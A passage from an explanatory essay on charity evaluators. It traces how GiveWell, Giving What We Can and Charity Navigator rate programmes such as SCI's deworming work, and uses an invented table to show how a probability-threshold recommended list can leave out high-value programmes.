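| SCI Foundation | about 13, according to GiveWell | yes | no |

The bar explains the first two results but not the third. Iodine Global Network, a former GiveWell standout, had a badge, but SCI, a former top charity, did not. Giving What We Can was waiting for Founders Pledge to finish a new review of deworming, and neither evaluator was recommending SCI at the time. Kaufman objected that GiveWell had removed SCI because of uncertainty, not because of a lower estimate, and that Founders Pledge was more willing to accept risk.

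Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can replied that the ratings were rough and would need a lot of explanation for a general audience. In August 2023, after the new Founders Pledge research, Giving What We Can gave the badge to SCI, by then called Unlimit Health, and to the deworming programmes run by Sightsavers and Evidence Action. The END Fund stayed on the site without a badge. That research wasn't public either, so donors could see that the badges had changed but couldn't check why.

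Giving What We Can now spends more of its effort on assessing the evaluators. It investigated GiveWell in 2025 and currently directs its global health fund to GiveWell as the best option it knows of. Its *Donation platform* has ten recommendations for 2026. This makes the donor's choice easier, but the donor now depends on the judgements of both the evaluators and Giving What We Can.

Charity Navigator, a large American rating site, includes a score for impact in its ratings. A score can show differences that a badge doesn't, but the problems GiveWell met in 2010 also apply to scores. Donors need to know whether a high score means that a charity does well compared with all charities or only with similar ones, whether the charity can use more money, and what a missing score means. Visitors can also use Charity Navigator's shorter list, *Cost-Effective Organizations Saving Lives Globally*,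 which it updated in November 2026.

### What a list gains and what it hides

A short list is useful because most donors won't study a model. In 2010, one GiveWell reader used the star ratings to decide which reviews to read. In 2025, about 95% of the money GiveWell raised came from donors who let it choose the charities. For them, the four top charities may serve mainly as examples of the work GiveWell trusts most, and so as a reason to trust it with the rest.

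How much value is lost by using a list depends on which programmes it leaves out. Suppose an evaluator lists a programme only if it has at least an 80% chance of exceeding 6x. The table applies this rule to the four invented programmes after correcting for noise. The likely range extends one standard error either side of the corrected value.

| Programme | Expected value | Likely range | Room | Chance of exceeding 6x | On the list? |
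|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 9.5x | 7x to 12x | $5m | 89% | yes |
| A | 9.0x | 7x to 11x | $10m | 95% | yes |
| B | 7.1x | 3x to 11x | $20m | 61% | no |
| D | 6.9x | 6x to 8x | $50m | 82% | yes |

B is off the list, like deworming, although its expected value is slightly higher than D's. A donor with $30m who followed the list would fund C and A, then D instead of B, and would do only about 1% less good. If the evaluator required a 90% chance instead, only A would qualify, and the list would leave out C, which has the highest expected value.

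The loss is much larger when the list leaves out an excellent programme because it is too new or too uncertain. If GiveWell's 2022 estimate for the syphilis programme was right, $1m did 3.5 times as much good there as at a top charity that just met the 10x bar, but a donor who saw only the list couldn't have known that.

A charity's page could show the first four columns of the table in one line, such as "about 9x, probably between 7x and 11x, can use $10m". That would answer two of the objections to stars, since it uses one scale for every programme and shows how much money each can use. It would still depend on GiveWell's judgements about how much a life is worth compared with income, so donors with other values would need to adjust it. Charities that publish nothing would have no numbers to show, so the most accurate entry for them is "not assessed".
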